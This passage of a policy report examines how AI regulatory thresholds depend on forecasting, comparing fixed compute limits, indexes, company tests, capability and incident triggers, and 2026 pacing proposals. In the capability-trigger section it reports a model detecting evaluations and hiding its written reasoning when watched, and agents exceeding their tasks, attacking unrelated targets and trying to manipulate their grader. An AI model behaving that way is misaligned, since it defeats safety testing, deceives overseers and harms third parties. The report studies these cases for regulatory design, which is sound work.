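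That match is a little less impressive than it looks, because they chose the setting to fit the same errors. They also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies that had not clearly improved over the whole period, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast. A forecaster who has to estimate *s* from the same ten years of data also needs wider intervals. With independent shocks, the factors become 18 at five years and about 110 at ten.

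Technologies that improved faster also had noisier trends. DNA sequencing, the fastest in the sample, fell in cost by more than half each year and had an *s* of 0.36 orders of magnitude. Training compute has grown faster than any of the 53 technologies improved, which is another reason to doubt the 0.25 figure.

The formula assumes that the drift never changes. Farmer and Lafond found some breaks in trend in their data, but concluded that these were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. Still, an interval based on *s* from a period without breaks will be too narrow to allow for one. Suppose growth in training compute fell immediately from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales. The forecast would be twice too high after one year and 32 times too high after five, and the outcome would fall below the 90% interval in the third year. If growth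 fell to 3.6-fold, which might happen if training runs stopped getting longer, the forecast would be five times too high after five years, but the outcome would still be within the interval.

### Experts or trends?

A regulator could ask experts for a forecast instead. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested both approaches on six energy technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists them as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyzer (a device that makes hydrogen from water). The researchers collected experts' probability ranges from past surveys, made forecasts with four statistical models that extend past trends, and compared both sets with actual costs in 2019.

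CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' 90% intervals contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. However, both methods predicted slower cost declines than occurred for five of the six. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector, so the six results are not six independent tests. The longest forecast horizon was ten years, and the researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts.

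Other evidence also suggests that experts are overconfident. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that outcomes too often fall outside experts' ranges. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind power specialists surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what a similar survey had predicted five years earlier.

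But a computer model can be much worse than a simple trend. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections by nine energy-economy modeling teams of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which cuts them by 80% in a decade, while 2.6% a year cuts them by 23%. Such models often assume limits on how cheap a technology can get or how fast companies can build it, and solar power had already broken some of those limits.

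More data does not necessarily help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on how much of a product the world had made, and found the production-based forecasts only slightly better. In practice, forecasters using that method would also have to predict future production.

So the evidence favors simple trends with tested error ranges, though much of it comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Farmer co-wrote both the 2015 and 2022 studies, and Way worked on both energy studies. Experts may be more useful for judging what drives a trend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customizing, and researchers then look up how fast the costs of similar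 technologies have fallen. An AI regulator might similarly ask chip engineers whether memory production will hold back growth, but base the 2031 FLOP forecast on the trend.

### What the errors cost

Whether a factor of 13 is tolerable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Economists weigh such errors in the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop pays $55 for a Christmas ornament and sells it for $80 before Christmas or $40 afterwards. The shop misses out on $25 in profit for each ornament it is short and loses $15 on each one left over.

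The shop should add another ornament as long as the expected gain is larger than the expected loss, so it should stop when

probability that demand is no higher than the order = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + excess cost)

Here that is 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5%. The shop has a 45% chance of selling six or fewer and a 75% chance of selling seven or fewer, so it should order seven.

A regulator can plan its staffing the same way. The earlier estimate for reviewing models above the European threshold in 2028 had a 90% interval of about 280 to 1,330 staff-years. If being one reviewer short is as bad as having one too many, the office should plan for the median, about 610. If it is three times as bad, the office should plan for the 75th percentile, about 840. If it is 19 times as bad, the office should plan for the 95th percentile, about 1,330, which is more than twice the median.

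The same reasoning applies to the threshold itself. Suppose the central forecast is that in five years a dangerous ability will require 10^25 FLOP, again with a 90% interval of a factor of 13 either way. Suppose also that legislators consider each order of magnitude too high 19 times as bad as each order of magnitude too low. They should then set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the forecast, about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

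A low threshold would cover many harmless models. If the duty is to file a form, legislators may accept this, and the forecast is good enough. If the duty is an expensive safety program, or if companies may not release the model without permission, setting the threshold too low or too high is harmful, and no choice of percentile avoids both errors. Legislators then need a forecast with a narrower interval, which usually means a shorter horizon.

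Planning for an extreme percentile also relies on the part of a forecast that is hardest to check. If a forecaster's stated 95th percentile is really the 85th, there is still about a one in five chance that ten outcomes will all fall below it.

### Seven conditions

The error formula and the cost rule are reliable only if the probabilities put into them are reliable. The cases in earlier sections suggest seven conditions under which those probabilities deserve some trust.

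The forecast quantity must be measurable, and people must keep measuring it the same way. Computer export limits failed this condition when officials abandoned MTOPS as their measure. Training compute meets it less clearly than it may seem to, because OpenAI's and Epoch AI's figures for AlphaGo Zero are far apart.

The trend behind a long-range forecast needs a cause that will last as long as the forecast. The long fall in the cost of computing had such a cause, because it partly sustained itself. The 3.4-month doubling in training compute that OpenAI reported relied instead on developers increasing their spending much faster than chips improved, which they could stop doing at any time.

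The horizon should be short compared with the time between breaks in the trend. US data centers' electricity use was nearly flat for about seven years before it took off, and the old trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss lasted about four. If breaks come at random every *b* years on average, the chance of getting through *t* years without one is

*e*^(−*t*/*b*)

If a break occurs every four years on average, the chance of no break is 78% over one year and 29% over five. Four years is a guess based on very few breaks, but even with one every ten years, the chance of five years without a break is only 61%.

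Forecasters should test their intervals on data they did not use to build the model. Kumar and Manning's retrodiction did not do this. Epoch AI's test used data up to 2019 to predict 2024, and its result was less favorable but more informative.

A forecast and the threshold based on it should have little effect on the quantity being forecast. The Digital Services Act does not affect how many children Europeans have, so it does not distort the population forecast it uses. But students do respond to forecasts of engineering shortages, and AI developers could respond to a compute threshold by training just below it. Heavier duties above the threshold would give them more reason to do so.

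It also helps if the forecaster has no stake in the answer. The industry that predicted Itanium servers would soon be widely available also wanted higher export limits. Farmer and Lafond mention vested interest as one source of bias in expert forecasts, and note that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Finally, there must be time to correct the threshold before an error does much damage. The export limit of 7,000 MTOPS stayed in force for about two years after the Stanford group expected it to be out of date. The relevant forecast horizon is therefore the time until the next review plus the time an amendment takes, however long the law lasts. With annual reviews and six months to amend, the horizon is 18 months. If shocks are independent, the 90% interval for training compute is then a factor of 3.5 either way instead of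 13.

Quick correction can make up for weaknesses in most of the other conditions, including an unexpected break in the trend, but not for a quantity that nobody can measure, because nobody will know the number needs correcting.

### Choosing without probabilities

Some policy analysts would not use probabilities for questions like these. In the RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. They argue that a policy designed around a best guess may fail when something surprising happens. They prefer a policy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures.

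In robust decision making, analysts use a computer to test each policy in hundreds to millions of possible futures. They often score a policy by its regret, the gap between its result and that of the best policy for that future. They look for the futures in which a promising policy does badly, revise the policy and run the test again. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early example that compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate.

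Climate policy has long had this disagreement. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters proposed assigning a single set of best-estimate probabilities to future emissions scenarios. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Climate change*, replied that this could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty and lead to costly adjustments later. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) applies similar thinking to AI. It recommends that policymakers be able to act early, expand the response if necessary and adapt it as conditions change.

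Long-range forecasts of AI capability fit the definition of deep uncertainty well. Experts disagree by decades about some milestones, and nobody has tested a five-year forecast interval for dangerous abilities. The definition fits forecasts of next year's training compute less well, because forecasters have a measured trend and some record of their errors.

Critics reply that people still use probabilities when a forecast leaves them out. According to *Deep Uncertainty*, university course notes for CEVE 421/521, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued that when experts decline to give probabilities, readers become confused and advocates can play up the extreme cases. The choice of futures to test may also contain unnoticed assumptions about probability.

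In the staffing example, suppose a missing reviewer costs three times as much as an idle one. An office that wants to keep its largest possible regret as small as it can should then hire three-quarters of the way from the lowest plausible need to the highest. For needs between 280 and 1,330, that is about 1,070 people. If one analyst insists on including a future that needs 1,836, the answer rises to about 1,450. The decision to count that future as plausible adds about 380 jobs, even though nobody has stated a probability. Stricter rules depend even more on the worst case, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome as often too conservative.

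Mogensen and Thorstad take the objection about hidden probabilities seriously but think that defenders of robustness may be able to answer it. They also point out that analysts can use the same simulations to show which probabilities would favor which policy. Officials then only have to judge whether the probability is above or below a cutoff. If the office will need either 610 or 1,330 reviewers, and shortages still cost three times as much as excess, hiring 1,330 is better whenever the chance of the larger need is above 25%. An official who puts that chance at 40% and one who puts it at 70% disagree about the forecast, but both should hire 1,330.

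## Which threshold designs depend least on foresight?

A rule triggered by a measured ability or a reported incident needs no forecast of dates, while a fixed numerical threshold needs the most foresight. Thresholds that move with the frontier, or that are based on a company's size, fall in between. But designs that need less foresight usually need more measurement, and developers hold most of the information that regulators would have to check.

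| Design | What regulators must know in advance | Who measures what |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | How fast compute will grow, and what models of that size will be able to do | The developer counts its training compute |
| Scheduled increase | The growth rate for as long as the law lasts | The developer counts its training compute |
| Index | Which published statistic will stay in step with the risk | A public body measures the index, and the developer its own figure |
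| Frontier-connected threshold | How far below the largest run models stop being a concern | Every leading developer reports its largest run |
| Company-based test | How much a company must spend to build a dangerous model | Accountants check spending or revenue |
| Capability trigger | Which abilities are dangerous, and how to test for them | The developer, a licensed tester or the government tests each model |
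| Incident trigger | Which events are a serious enough warning | Developers and victims report what happened |

### Fixed numbers and schedules

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year and misses small models that become capable. It also depends on how developers count compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that a legislature would have to settle: whether the repeated part of a training run counts twice if the run fails and restarts from an earlier point, whether all of a model's continued learning after release counts as training, and whether a smaller model is covered if it is built with a better design that a covered model discovered. American states could answer differently, so one state might regulate a model that its neighbor does not.

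Developers can also avoid a threshold if the counting rules leave out some of their compute. Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on a model, including 3 × 10^25 on repeated work and abandoned versions. If the rules ignore that part, the total is 9 × 10^25, which is below a threshold of 10^26. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) therefore recommends counting repeated work and discarded versions, along with any larger model whose answers the developer used for training.

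A legislature could instead write a schedule into the law, such as a threshold that rises fourfold every year. If the largest run actually grows fivefold a year, the gap between it and the threshold widens only threefold in five years, compared with 3,125-fold for a fixed number. But if growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, a threshold that starts at a tenth of the largest run overtakes the largest run after 4.9 years, and the law no longer covers anyone. A developer could also avoid coverage by delaying a run for a few months until the threshold has risen above it. And if the legislature wants the threshold to track a dangerous ability, a rising schedule moves in the wrong direction from the start, because the compute needed for that ability falls.

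### Indexes

An index ties the threshold to a published statistic, as the Digital Services Act ties its user threshold to the EU's population. AI law has no equally stable statistic, but a test based on training cost works partly like an index, since the amount of compute it allows rises as computing gets cheaper. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a minimum training cost of $100 million. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, legislators added the cost test because critics expected the compute threshold to cover far more than frontier models as prices fell.

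The chip performance a dollar buys grows about 1.49-fold each year, so $100 million would buy 7.3 times as much compute after five years. At recent rates, the largest training run would use 3,125 times as much compute in that time, mostly because developers are spending more, and a price index does not correct for that. A developer that owns its chips could also stay below $100 million by putting a low price on its own computing time, unless the law specifies a market price.

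### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Kumar and Manning's frontier-connected threshold is set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute, so regulators don't need to know how fast compute will grow. The number of newly covered models is forecast to stay level at about 15 a year.

The number of covered models stays level because the rule exempts larger and larger models. If the threshold rises fivefold a year while methods improve threefold, a model just below next year's threshold is as capable as one trained today with 15 times the current threshold's compute. Releasing a larger model also doesn't make earlier ones less dangerous, so if someone can use a 2026 model to help make a biological weapon, they can still do so after a larger one is released in 2028. Legislators could keep every model covered once it has qualified, but regulators would then have about 60 models to supervise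 after four years instead of a steady 15.

The rule also depends on developers disclosing their largest training runs. If a company has secretly completed a run ten times larger than Grok 4's, the largest known, the threshold should be ten times higher than regulators think. That company has little reason to disclose the run, because doing so would mainly free its competitors from the rule. The European Commission is more likely than most regulators to find out, because of the notifications it receives.

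Training one very large model could also exempt many that are more useful. If a company trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26. New models the size of GPT-5 or of most 2026 Claude models would then be exempt, even if they were more capable than the largest one. The company might raise the threshold this way without intending to avoid regulation.

### Tests of the company

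Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they suggest legislators could count spending on compute alone. American law already regulates many banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change quickly and the risk depends on how the whole firm operates. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve individual products, which change little once they are on sale.

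A company-based rule can cover risks that don't come from any one large model, and it also spares start-ups. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even though none of them exceeds a compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a test to need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. This is consistent with OpenAI's budget for research compute, which rose about 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025, while the largest training runs have been growing fivefold a year. But at 1.8-fold annual growth, a company that spends $100 million now would reach $1 billion in just under four years, so legislators would eventually have to revise this threshold too.

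A company could avoid the test by moving research into a separate firm or recording it as ordinary product development. California's law deals with part of this by counting affiliates' revenue. A harder case is a small company that spends $200 million and uses distillation to copy much of the ability of a larger rival's model. The test is meant to exempt small companies, so it would miss this one even if its accounts were accurate.

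Anthropic combined the approaches in a framework it published in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Requiring both a compute test and a financial test limits how many companies are covered, but a company can avoid the rules by not meeting one of them. Anthropic also proposed reviewing the criteria at least annually and eventually replacing compute with measures of capability.

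### Triggers on capability and incidents

With a capability trigger, legislators or an agency choose a dangerous ability, a test for it and the result at which extra duties begin. The trigger works the same way whether a model reaches that result in 2027 or 2035. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes this approach for AI that automates AI research. The level of automation likely to pose severe risks would be defined in advance. If a company exceeded it, the government would offer incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

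Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a trigger rewards developers for not testing. A company that never tests for a dangerous ability has nothing to report, and governments still rely on the companies for most of what they know about these risks. Mandatory outside testing would reduce this problem. Timing is harder to fix, because a dangerous ability may appear during training, when it is hardest to measure, or after release. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a model that passes its first test may need to be tested again.

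The tests are becoming less reliable. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model detected around half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers said they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The tests are also imprecise. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours, so regulators could not have determined whether the model met a 24-hour trigger.

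Companies have used capability triggers in their own safety policies, and they can change those triggers themselves. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's policy has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. This is a good reason to have someone other than the developer set the trigger, and it doesn't count against capability triggers in law.

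An incident trigger needs even less theory, because regulators respond to something that has already happened. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes an episode involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents reportedly went beyond their tasks, attacked unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system that was grading them. They did little damage, so regulators with such a trigger could have treated the episode as a warning without waiting for serious harm.

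But a disaster may come before any smaller incident has warned regulators. If warning incidents are four times as common as disasters, and both occur at random, there is a one in five chance that a disaster comes first. Developers can also avoid the trigger by underreporting incidents or by monitoring their systems less closely. The EU already requires providers of the largest models to report serious incidents, which gives regulators some of the data for such a trigger. As with measures of job losses, the count might rise only because people had started looking for incidents.

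### How revision powers have worked

The power to revise a threshold can make up for poor foresight, but only if somebody uses it. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission must amend the compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. Almost two years after the Act came into force, the Commission's official text still had the original threshold.

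LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note listing the compute threshold review as a priority for the year and work on the systemic-risk criteria as less urgent. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which tens of models were likely to pass within months, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

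The wording of the Act may be part of the reason. The phrase "when necessary" sets no date, and the two developments that Article 51(3) gives as examples could justify opposite changes. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

California's law does set a schedule, requiring the state's Department of Technology to assess the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. There is no record to judge yet. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must pass. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts this with the Commission's power to amend the number directly. The think tank wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which officials would update over time. That would avoid a rigid number, but the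 agency would face all the measurement problems of a capability trigger.

The two US federal thresholds of 10^26 ended before anyone could test them. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to tell the government about planned training runs above that figure, describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of adversarial tests. Grok 3, apparently the first model above 10^26, came out a month after President Trump revoked the order.

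The AI Diffusion Rule was published five days before the change of president, and WilmerHale dates its formal withdrawal to November 2026. For those 22 months, exporters had exact numbers but could not be sure the rule would ever apply to them. Kumar and Manning had noted that the Bureau of Industry and Security could raise or lower the rule's compute threshold, but the bureau never needed to. An accurate five-year forecast is of little use when the rule that relies on it is withdrawn within two years.

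### The pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026 several people in the industry proposed slowing AI development based on what developers observe rather than on predictions of when a given ability will arrive. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

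Under the speed limit, a company that finishes a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, safety work would be exempt.

The waiting period slows a company more when the company is moving faster, without anyone having to forecast the pace of progress. If a company produces a new model every six months, a 90-day wait keeps the newest one out of capabilities research for half that time. If it produces one every month, its researchers must always work with a model about three generations old.

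Its weak point is the phrase "significantly greater capabilities", because a developer could release a series of small improvements and argue that none was significant. Regulators would also need to see how the developer uses its models internally, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees.

The effect may be modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modeled a 60- to 90-day wait that started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. In the model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both results are very uncertain. Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers far too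 short. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts improving itself, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

For the frontier as a whole, Amodei would let an agency block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he proposes no values for those thresholds. Lifland would instead limit the compute that companies may use for AI research. Officials could verify such a cap more easily than a judgment about safety. To set it, though, they would have to estimate how much progress a given amount of research compute will produce, and the estimate will go out of date as methods improve.

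OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss as one of the measures for common limits. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning. Such a limit would not need a forecast of how quickly loss falls, because the same limit would apply at any rate. At the rate METR measured for OpenAI before 2026, going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years, and at the rate since then it would take less than five months.

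Loss is hard to measure the same way at every company. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. A model with a loss of 0.80 on tokens that average four characters has a loss of 0.20 per character. Another model with a loss of 0.95 on five-character tokens has a loss of 0.19 per character, so it predicts better even though its reported loss is higher. Regulators can make that conversion, but they would also need every company to use the same test text, and that text must be one that nobody has trained on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers the companies' scores not directly comparable, and that Pachocki proposed no first limit or date.

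Developers could also keep the loss above the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Pachocki acknowledges the measure does not capture. Caputo (2025) had warned of a similar problem for rules based on pretraining compute, which could lose their basis if pretraining stopped driving progress. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz still considers loss much better than compute alone, because loss reflects more efficient methods. That is true of pretraining methods, so loss could be a useful second measure for models below a compute threshold.

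### Certainty for companies

The best argument for a simple fixed number is that everyone can know in advance whether it applies. A company that orders chips for a training run two years away can budget for the legal duties at the same time. A fixed number also leaves officials less discretion, so companies have less to gain from lobbying them over individual cases.

A capability trigger is much worse for planning, because the company learns the result only after paying to train the model. If a test blocks a model like Grok 4 from release, the company may lose most of the roughly $500 million spent on training. A frontier-connected threshold is easier to plan around than it seems, because it only moves up. The company can't know whether a competitor's larger run will exempt its model, but it can treat today's figure as the worst case.

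Certainty is worth less if the number no longer identifies the models that matter, and the American cases show that a precise number doesn't protect companies from a change of government. The harm from a poor number also depends on the duty it triggers. Heim and Koessler would let compute alone trigger some precautionary safety measures, provided that regulators can remove them if they prove unnecessary. A fixed number is the best of these designs for notification, which is a small burden, but the case for measuring capability is stronger when a duty could stop a release, even though it leaves investors less certain.

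Legislators can make a fixed threshold easier to correct while keeping most of its certainty. They could require officials to decide on the number every year, and have it change by a published formula if officials miss the deadline. A new number could apply only to training runs that start at least six months later, so that companies have notice and their duties don't change halfway through a run.

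In the United States, the law would have to explicitly give an agency the power to update a threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how an agency's own definitions have become more vulnerable in court, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law and expect clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. If an agency updates a threshold on weak legal authority, companies could wait years for a court to decide which number applies.
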